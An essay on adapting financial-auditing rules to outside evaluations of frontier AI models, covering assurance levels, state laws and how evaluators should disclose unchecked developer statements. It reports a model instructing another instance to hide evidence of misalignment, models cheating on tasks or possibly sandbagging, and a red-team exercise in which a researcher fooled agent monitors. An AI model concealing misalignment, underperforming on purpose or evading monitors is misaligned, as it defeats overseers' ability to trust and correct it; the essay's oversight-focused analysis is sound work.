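*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) argues that developers can't earn trust just by publishing more, because they have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details secret. Financial auditing offers an alternative, in which outsiders read very sensitive information and publish only their conclusions. Auditors have also worked out how to manage conflicts of interest, how to distinguish error from fraud, and how to combine checks on specific claims with checks on a company's internal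 controls.

They also want AI auditing to start before a disaster forces it. Drug companies, for example, did not need approval to sell a medicine until after one called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has flaws. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They also note that the public expects an audit to guarantee there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if AI auditing became common.

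The best support for applying auditing's rules to AI evaluation may be that AI evaluators have already had problems that auditors have rules for. Anthropic's scan of its training environments failed on 4% of them, which is a completeness problem. METR received OpenAI's most critical answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it knew which version was final, which is a dating problem.

### Four levels of assurance

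Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What deception it could catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Most of what the company says | No deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | That the areas it samples are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | Cherry-picked test results, but not long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
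| 3: High | That its monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

A developer might state that it never trained a model against the model's chain of thought. At level 1, an auditor would record the statement and rely on it. At level 2, the auditor would look at samples of the model's training logs and repeat some of the developer's tests, but the developer could still keep the relevant runs out of the samples. At level 3, the auditor would have the training data and a full account of how the developer used its computing power, so the developer would struggle to hide a major training run. At level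 4, several independent teams would also check the hardware that produced those records and inspect the developer's buildings without warning.

The higher levels offer more protection against lies than against honest mistakes. Anthropic had complete access to its own training code but still trained several models before noticing that its scoring software could read the chain of thought. An auditor with the same access could miss the same bug unless it checked what the scoring software received.

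Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though they acknowledge that some professions would not call a level 1 assessment an audit. In January, they thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026, and level 3 possibly by early 2027, if investment began soon. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol still looked like level 1, since METR tested the model through an interface and used OpenAI's written answers about the rest.

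### The case for caution

Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, so two auditors who examine the same sales should get similar totals. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules. For example, there was no standard for how METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, though the choice greatly changed the model's estimated time horizon. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

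Auditors can also check a company's financial records against records held by others. Other companies record its sales as purchases, and its bank has its own record of the cash, so a letter to the right bank could have exposed Wirecard's fraud. Nobody outside an AI developer has a second copy of its training logs. A cloud provider might be able to confirm how much computing power the developer used, but not what the model learned.

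Liability is weak in both auditing and AI evaluation. Germany's audit regulator could still fine EY and ban it from new work, while an AI evaluator that carelessly endorses a dangerous model mainly risks its reputation. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

They also note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so this is a difference of degree. But a listed company that dismisses its auditor must hire another, while a developer that stops inviting METR can often go without a replacement.

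Another problem is that AI models change much faster than annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. An evaluator may also evaluate the wrong model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an internal research model, which an evaluation of OpenAI's next public release would not have covered.

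The problem least familiar to an auditor is that the model itself may mislead the developer, whereas stock in a warehouse doesn't change because someone is counting it. If a model hides its behaviour successfully, the developer can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. METR reports that in incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about the environment METR was testing it in.

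A model that deceives its developer is most like a company employee who deceives the managers. Companies guard against this by dividing up tasks, so that the person who pays the suppliers does not also check the payments. A developer could similarly stop a model from working on the software that tests it, which Anthropic did not do with Opus 4.6.

These are good reasons to expect less from an AI evaluation than from a financial audit, but they don't justify ignoring auditing's rules about weak evidence. An auditor that can't rely on outside records or legal penalties needs to be more careful about what it concludes from a manager's statement.

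### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the leading developers, accepts that outside assessments are useful but wants ones that "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It argues that a developer's staff know their systems best, while outsiders contribute independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. It also says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

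The Forum is particularly cautious about letting outsiders repeat a developer's tests. An exact repeat may require techniques that are trade secrets, or infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. It also takes a lot of time and computing power, and models do not give the same answer every time.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to limit what an evaluator publishes but a weaker reason to limit what it sees, because financial auditors routinely read confidential contracts and payroll records. Security is a stronger reason to limit access, because a developer can't get a model's weights back if someone steals them from an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on computers the developer monitors, which would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Many of auditing's rules, such as those that would have a developer count its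 training runs or date a letter, don't require access to the weights.

Few dispute that outside assessment should complement developers' own testing, since financial auditors don't replace a company's accountants either. The disagreement is over who decides how much checking to do. In the Forum's description, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look, partly based on how close a model is to a danger threshold. Checking more when the risk is higher is sensible, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close the model seems to be. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will also order too little checking.

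The Forum's own report makes a good argument for repeating tests. It says replication "often reveals subtle but important issues", such as errors in how the developer ran the original test, or scores that change when a prompt's wording changes slightly. A review of the test's design would not catch an error in how the developer ran it.

The shortage of qualified assessors is a good reason not to require deep audits of every developer immediately. A sudden requirement could lead to many poor audits. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

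### METR's view of its own pilots

METR is more positive about voluntary evaluations than some critics are. It called its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol "an excellent step forward", but acknowledged that it was not robust formal oversight. METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the evaluation's text only for confidential information, so METR relied on OpenAI's word about the review as well as about the model.

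METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows the value and limits of a pilot. METR reports that the process led to several revisions of both the report and the review, including Anthropic's correction about training pressure. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at level 1, where an auditor can't detect intentional concealment. Anthropic cooperated, but a developer that wanted to deceive its reviewer could probably have left an incident out of every draft, and METR's single staff interview would have been unlikely to reveal it.

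Pilots can also set precedents. Brundage and colleagues point out that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what formal oversight can later require. That is a reason to run pilots now and to worry about their terms. If evaluators repeatedly accept a developer's right to block publication, lawmakers might later treat that right as normal.

### Would the law cover a false private answer?

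Two American states have laws against false statements about AI risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks.

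New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The wording in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* is almost the same as California's.

Suppose M's developer tells an evaluator in a private email that it never trained M against its chain of thought, knowing this is false. Neither law says a false statement must be public to be covered. According to the National Law Review, New York's original version covered only documents that developers produced under the Act. The final wording has no such limit, so it plausibly covers the email. A court could still read it more narrowly, because the surrounding provisions mostly concern what developers must publish.

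The statement also has to be about catastrophic risk or its management. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is what worries M's evaluator. But the developer could argue that its email was about a technical detail of training. The evaluator could make that harder to argue by stating the connection in its question: "Do you rely on M's chain of thought to manage this risk, and have you ever trained against it?"

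Both laws exempt a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake is probably not a violation. But a developer that sincerely gave a wrong answer without checking easily available records might still be liable, because good faith alone is not enough. A California Legislature analysis lists this exemption among the changes that weakened SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

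That maximum applies to each violation, and only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine can't exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so an evaluator can't sue over a false answer.

The attorney general would also have to find out about the email. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation, but legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. An outside evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement might therefore need legal advice before reporting a lie.

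Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they exclude smaller models, however capable. They also prohibit misleading statements but not withholding information. A developer that knows of a bad log may be breaking the law if it hands over 50 clean logs and describes them as typical, but may not be if it hands them over without comment. The SEC's rule is broader because it prohibits any action to mislead an auditor.

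The developer would be easier to prosecute if it later cited the evaluator's favourable conclusion in its own public report, knowing that the conclusion depended on a lie. The report would contain a misleading statement about risk, and the email would be evidence that the developer knew.

### What the law says about access

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives evaluators a right to see anything. Large developers have to describe their approach to using outside assessors and report how far assessors were involved with each new model, but they could presumably comply by reporting that no assessors were involved. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require them.

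*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

The state had already moved in this direction two months before their report came out. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports on two laws that the governor signed in September. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which must show expertise and independence from the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors can carry out "covered" audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes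 these as assessments of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of whether a model can automate AI research might not count.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by its governor in July, that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop reports. Under the law, these developers can't avoid an audit by declining to invite an auditor, but they may still have a lot of influence over who audits them and what the auditor sees.

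The July 2025 version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with access more directly. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, they also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its chain of thought. This access would help evaluators test the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show them how the developer trained it.

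### Which rules transfer

Evaluators can adopt some of auditing's rules immediately because those rules only govern how an evaluator reasons. Others depend on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and a few are based on assumptions about companies that are not true of AI models.

| Auditing rule | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written statement is never enough by itself | Now | The evaluator decides what it concludes |
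| One wrong answer casts doubt on the others | Now | This too is up to the evaluator |
| A senior person signs, close to the date of the report | Now | The developer only has to agree, and it costs little |
| The auditor tests whether the company's data are complete | Now, in part | Developers can supply counts and samples, but no outsider has matching records |
| A refusal to answer rules out a clean opinion | Needs new institutions | In a voluntary evaluation, the developer can leave |
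| Misleading the auditor is illegal | Needs new institutions | Current state laws may not cover private answers, and do not clearly cover omissions |
| The auditor confirms facts directly with an outsider | Needs new institutions | Cloud providers would need a duty to answer, and could confirm only some facts |
| Two firms can divide responsibility for an opinion | Needs new institutions | Evaluators have no common standards or licences |
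| One sum of money defines which errors matter | Does not fit | Test scores and catastrophic risks have no common unit |
| One opinion covers a whole year | Does not fit | Developers change their models too often |

The rule on refusals is the hardest to apply to AI evaluation. An evaluator can already withhold its conclusion, and it should if the conclusion depends on the missing answer. But this does the developer little harm if nobody was expecting a conclusion. Illinois's requirement could change that, because a developer that needs an audit every year has more to lose when an auditor won't sign.

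Auditors' use of written statements from managers carries over to AI evaluation only for some subjects. A developer can state what it did to a model, what its staff have seen the model do and how they checked, but it can't vouch in the same way for how the model would behave if the model believed nobody was watching. An evaluator should treat any statement about that as an opinion and ask for the evidence behind it.

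## How should an evaluator disclose what it relied on?

Readers don't know how much an evaluator's conclusion depends on a developer's statements unless the evaluator tells them. METR has tried several ways of disclosing this since 2025, and readers can learn quite different things from each.

### What readers can learn from METR's disclosures

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table that pairs five of its assumptions with nine statements from OpenAI, and noted below it that it had not independently verified any of the statements. Readers can see which statements support each assumption and question any that look weak. For example, METR assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to undermine OpenAI's security. One of OpenAI's supporting statements was that the model performed security-critical functions only with "some human oversight". That could mean that a person approves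 every action or that somebody looks at a log once a week. METR had more detail than it published and considered the table an accurate summary, but readers can't tell how much oversight there was.

The table also doesn't show whether the conclusion would hold if one of OpenAI's statements were false, such as its statement that training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did this kind of analysis for its own measurement. It reported that the model's time horizon would rise from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes if METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes if METR counted cheating as success. Neither change would have affected its conclusion.

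In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR published the questions in its checklist but not the answers, or even whether Anthropic had confirmed each of the ten assumptions. Readers can infer that no answer was alarming enough to stop METR from agreeing that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic confirmed every assumption. METR revealed part of only one answer, because it needed that answer to explain an objection. The answer was about training pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic had to correct it.

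The same review discloses that an earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR dropped some issues because Anthropic had improved its report and others because Anthropic had satisfied METR privately, but a reader can't tell which issues were dropped for which reason.

METR made this much clearer in March 2026, when it published both versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and listed the nine issues it had removed between them. It also noted where private correspondence with Anthropic had resolved an issue or led METR to treat it as less serious.

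These labels vary in how much they reveal. For example, METR dropped its concern about the model's refusals without telling readers Anthropic's explanation. In another case, METR wanted Anthropic to check whether the model writes about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks, and removed the issue after Anthropic replied that it generally does. Readers know about that reply, so a researcher who has seen the model behave differently can object.

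The third issue was that METR wanted Anthropic to state how the model performed on a test of whether it could misbehave very rarely. Anthropic privately confirmed that the model's performance was low and then added information to its own report, and METR removed the issue completely. This is the best outcome for readers because they can read what Anthropic published.

But "resolved" could mean either that the evaluator saw the underlying evidence or that it only received the developer's description of it. A reader could easily assume the evaluator saw the evidence.

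METR's May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research had a different problem. In an updated version, METR dropped a significant issue because it expected Anthropic to correct its count of the survey answers, so METR was assessing a text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR disclosed this and recommended that people read the original version.

### Why a redaction statement is not enough

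METR put its standard one-line redaction statement at the top of the Frontier Risk Report. If it had disagreed with a company about an important cut, it could have issued a "qualified" statement instead, much as an auditor qualifies an opinion. METR acknowledges that its judgement of what was important was subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting details that did not lead to a qualified statement.

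However, a redaction statement covers only what a developer cut from the evaluator's text, not what the evaluator accepted without checking. Two of METR's publications from autumn 2026 show how much the two can differ.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Someone who read only the redaction statement might think that METR had checked Anthropic's facts and published everything it found. The one-sentence note about access corrects this. The review can help a reader judge whether Anthropic's argument follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate.

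For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access than in the October review, so it had to trust Anthropic less. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR more. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

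METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might reach a different conclusion if they could see the evidence. If the evidence were a simple count, a competent evaluator could report whether it was above or below some limit, and most experts would agree.

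*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers it valuable for outsiders to verify companies' claims. But she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, readers should give less weight to an evaluator's private judgement about a model than to an accountant's private judgement about an invoice.

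### What to disclose for each item

An evaluator should disclose the source of each piece of information it relied on, who vouched for that information and when, what the evaluator did to check it, and how the conclusion would change if it were false.

The evaluator should state whether the developer ran the test, selected the data or only made a statement. For a test score, readers also need to know which version of the test the developer used. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's models o3 and o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave them a harder version that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, so an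 expert could have suspected that it was too easy to show a difference. Without that information, a reader would probably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

An evaluator should disclose who vouched for each statement it relied on, and when. A name or job title lets readers judge whether the person was likely to know. The date shows whether the statement could apply to the final version of the model.

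An evaluator should say specifically how it checked the developer's evidence. "Reviewed" could mean anything from skimming a summary to repeating an experiment. "Read 20 of the 34 failed attempts, chosen at random" is much more informative and not much longer.

An evaluator should say how its conclusions would change if something it relied on turned out to be false. This is the most useful disclosure and probably the hardest to write. Reed and colleagues compared three developers' model reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting evaluations, and found that none gave concrete conditions that would show its conclusions about the model's abilities to be wrong. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, asking Anthropic to specify which evidence would change the conclusion if that evidence turned out to be incorrect.

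METR's June progress report (2026) shows how this can work. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. With that access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A reader can see that this conclusion would be undermined by a model that could plan without writing the plan down where a monitor would read it.

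Disclosing the check also matters to anyone who uses the evaluation to fill a gap in a developer's report. Reed and colleagues explain that under STREAM, a developer that leaves out sensitive details can still get credit for them if a third party attests to them. That is reasonable if the third party looked at the details, but not if it only asked the developer, because the credit would then rest on the developer's own statement.

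### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the invented model M treats its hacking test as secret. The evaluator can publish a conclusion about the risk of a cyberattack, but not the tasks, the scores or how the developer trained M. It can still publish this table.

| Item | Who vouched for it | What the evaluator did | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's score on the developer's hacking test | Head of model testing, 2 March | Regraded a random sample of the failed attempts, with a 98% chance of catching an error if there were enough to matter | The conclusion fails if the true score reaches the evaluator's limit |
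| Logs of M's use inside the company, which the developer filtered | Head of security, 2 March | Read every log it received, but did not learn how many the developer had removed | The conclusion stands, unless a missing log shows M succeeding at a break-in |
| A statement about whether training affected M's chain of thought | Chief technology officer, 9 March | Asked how the developer knew, but saw no code or training records | The evaluator has no basis for its conclusion |

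The 98% figure lets readers judge how strong the check was without revealing the score. M solved 6 of the 40 tasks and the evaluator's limit was 10, so an error in the score would matter only if at least four of the 34 recorded failures were really successes. If four were, a random sample of 20 failures would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. The check would not catch other problems, such as the developer trying too little to bring out M's skill.

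The evaluator could hide all of this in its conclusion:

> M poses a low risk of carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own. The evaluator reached this conclusion after extensive testing and a review of confidential information from the developer.

Both sentences could be literally true, but most readers would assume that the evaluator had checked the confidential information. They could not tell that the conclusion depends on a statement the evaluator did not check.

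Here is a version that makes the reliance clear:

> M poses a low risk of carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own if the developer's statement about M's training is correct. The evaluator did not verify that statement. If the statement is wrong, M may have failed the tests on purpose, and the evaluator can draw no conclusion about the risk. The evaluator also used a score from the developer's own test and checked a sample of the grading. It read logs that the developer had selected, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

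This version is longer, but it doesn't reveal the tasks, scores or training methods. The condition is in the same sentence as the finding, so anyone who quotes only the first sentence will still include the condition. The logs come last because they matter least. If the evaluator presented all three items as equally important, readers could easily miss that one of them could invalidate the conclusion.

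### When the information is confidential

As the table shows, an evaluator can say what type of fact it relied on, whether it checked the fact and whether its conclusion depends on it, without stating the fact. METR did some of this for GPT-5, but in an online comment rather than in the report. There, Sato listed the kinds of information METR had redacted: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. This was useful, but most readers of the report probably never saw the comment.

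It is better to mark gaps where they occur. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues put curly brackets around their paraphrases of an agent's chain of thought, which they used because OpenAI had limited direct quotations. They used angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers can therefore distinguish the agent's words from the investigators' interpretation.

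Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some facts secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. But these are much weaker reasons for withholding whether the evaluator checked the facts, because a competitor can't copy a training method by learning that METR did not see the training logs.

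Sometimes even naming the type of fact reveals something about the fact itself. If an evaluator publishes a reassuring conclusion that depends on a developer's statement about the chain of thought, readers will guess that the developer denied putting pressure on the chain of thought. Developers probably won't mind in most cases, since they want people to believe it. But a label such as "the number of models that share a scratchpad" could reveal an unannounced technique. The evaluator could then use a broader label, such as "a fact about how the model works".

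Broader labels are less useful to readers. In the last row of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max table, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to its assumptions. An evaluator that uses such a broad label can still say whether it checked the information and how its conclusion would change without it.

Vague wording can also mislead readers about a number. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up in the company's research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

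Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3. An evaluator that has seen both versions can say whether the public one gives a fair impression, usually without publishing the number.

### Whether to disclose, narrow or decline

Disclosure doesn't make up for weak evidence. If an evaluator thinks an important statement is probably false, it shouldn't publish a conclusion that relies on it, even with a note attached.

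Suppose the evaluator will call M's risk low only if it thinks there is less than a 5% chance that M could really solve 10 or more of the tasks. The evaluator puts that chance at 1% if the developer's statement about training is true, and at 30% if the statement is false, because M might then have failed on purpose. The overall chance depends on how likely the statement is to be false.

| Chance that the statement is false | Chance that M could reach the limit | What the evaluator can publish |
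|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | Low risk, with the reliance disclosed |
| 10% | 3.9% | Low risk, with the reliance disclosed |
| 20% | 6.8% | Low risk only if the statement is true |
| 44% | 14% | Low risk only if the statement is true, or no conclusion |

The dividing line is at about 14%. The 44% in the last row comes from an earlier example, where it was the chance that there was an error even though the developer, which missed most of its own errors, had denied it. The evaluator could not call the risk low based on such a denial. An evaluator's real estimates will be much rougher than these, but working through them forces the evaluator to decide how much it trusts the statement before writing the conclusion.

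Disclosing an assumption is enough when the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were false, as with M's logs, or when the evaluator has checked the assumption well enough that it is unlikely to be false, as with M's score.

**The evaluator should narrow its conclusion** when the evidence supports a smaller claim than the evaluator wanted to make. It can add a condition, as in the second version of the conclusion about M. It can also report how M performed in the tests without claiming what M can do, or limit the conclusion to one version of M.

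Splitting a conclusion into separate findings can also help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR had given only an overall verdict, readers would have missed the second finding, which may matter more for the next model.

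A conditional conclusion is most useful to readers who can find out whether the condition is true. A regulator might be able to demand M's training records, and an insurer could refuse to cover the developer until somebody has checked them. A member of the public can do neither, so the evaluator could help them decide what to believe in the meantime by estimating how likely the condition is to be true and explaining why.

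**The evaluator should decline to give an overall conclusion** if that conclusion depends on a statement that could easily be false, and the developer could have allowed a check but refused. It should also decline if the conclusion depends on so many unchecked statements that it would only mean "the model is safe if everything the developer told us is true", because the evaluator would then be repeating the developer's argument under its own name.

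The third is when the developer wants to remove the condition from the published text. That would leave the first version of M's conclusion, and an evaluator that knows about the condition should not publish a conclusion without it. Even a developer that can redact only confidential information could try to remove the condition by arguing that it reveals something about training. The evaluator should therefore agree on the wording of such conditions with the developer before starting work.

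An evaluator that declines to give an overall conclusion should still publish its own measurements, such as M's performance on the tests it ran, and explain why it stopped there. Otherwise readers may be left with only the developer's account, when a narrower finding would often serve them better than no finding. If the developer can veto publication, the evaluator may not be able to publish even this much unless it negotiated the right in advance.

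### When a statement turns out to be false

In March 2026 METR promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic changed its public report in a way that materially affected METR's opinions, and it made a similar promise in May. Neither promise clearly covers a case where the developer's document stays the same but a fact behind it turns out to be wrong.

In one such case, about a month after METR's March review, Anthropic disclosed that scoring software had been able to read the chain of thought during part of Opus 4.6's training.

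The developer should have to tell the evaluator as soon as it has good reason to doubt a statement the evaluator relied on. If it waits until it finishes its own investigation, people could be relying on the old conclusion for months. The disclosure table records who vouched for each statement, which helps identify who should report a problem with it. In M's case, the chief technology officer would be responsible for reporting a problem with the statement about training.

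The evaluator then needs to decide what to do about its conclusion. This will be easier if it wrote down, before publishing, what would happen to the conclusion if the statement were false, because it had no published conclusion to defend at that point. Suppose M's developer discovers in June that its scoring software could read M's chain of thought in one small training environment. According to the table, the evaluator no longer has a basis for its conclusion. But such a small exposure may not have changed M's behaviour, so permanently withdrawing the conclusion could be an overreaction.

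A sensible rule would have the evaluator suspend the conclusion immediately and publish a note explaining why. It could then set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to restore, narrow or withdraw the conclusion. If the developer instead found a missing log in which M had tried to break into a server and failed, the evaluator would correct its description of the logs and keep the conclusion unchanged.

An evaluator should put a correction at the top of the original report, because people who saved a link to that report may not see a new page. The correction should be dated, and the old wording should remain available. A developer that cited the evaluation in its own system card should add the correction there too, since many of its readers will never open the evaluator's report.

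The duty should last as long as anyone cites the evaluation as evidence. Developers replace models quickly, but an evaluator may use its findings about M to argue that M's successor is also safe. If the statement about M was false, that argument may fail.

The evaluator should also correct errors that made a model look more dangerous than it was. If it corrects only the errors that favoured the developer, the developer will have less reason to trust it, and readers will misjudge how often the developer's information is wrong.

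### Three objections

These disclosures risk becoming boilerplate, and there are already signs of this. METR's two November publications about Anthropic start with the same two sentences about Anthropic's right to redact information. METR then adds useful information only in the acceleration assessment, where it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence.

An evaluator can test a caveat by asking whether the same sentence would be true in each of its last five reports. If so, the sentence belongs on a general methods page. An explanation of what happens if a particular statement is wrong is much harder to make generic, which is another reason to include one.

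Readers may ignore even a specific caveat. There is little direct evidence about how people read AI evaluations, but the public expects more from financial audits than auditors promise. Some readers do notice caveats. One commenter on METR's Frontier Risk Report thought a footnote about METR's relationships with the companies might be the most important part. However, people who comment on such reports are probably unusually careful readers.

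An evaluator should therefore assume that most people will see only one sentence of its report, probably in a news story or the developer's announcement, and should put the most important condition in that sentence. The evaluator could also require the developer to include the condition whenever it quotes the conclusion. The table is mainly for regulators, insurers and other evaluators, who have more reason to read it and can use it to decide what to ask the developer next.

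A harder objection to answer is that full disclosure will discourage developers from sharing information. METR takes this risk seriously. In the Frontier Risk Report, it acknowledges that wanting to maintain good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it objected to. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

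Leaving out such claims seems reasonable. But if the evaluator did not check an important statement, leaving that out would mislead readers about the evaluator's own work.

Disclosure can also encourage developers to share more. Suppose one developer lets the evaluator inspect its training records and another only answers questions. If the evaluator discloses this difference, the first developer gets an unconditional conclusion and the second gets a conditional one. Otherwise, both may get the same favourable conclusion, in which case the first developer gains nothing by being more open.

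Anthropic's recent agreement with METR suggests that at least one developer will tolerate blunt disclosure. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that details were redacted and whether its findings depended on them. METR used this right to tell readers that they could not see most of the best evidence. Other developers might refuse such terms, and an evaluator can't force them to accept while evaluations remain voluntary. If a developer refuses, the evaluator may have to offer a smaller service, such as private advice on the developer's tests, without publishing a conclusion that the developer could cite.
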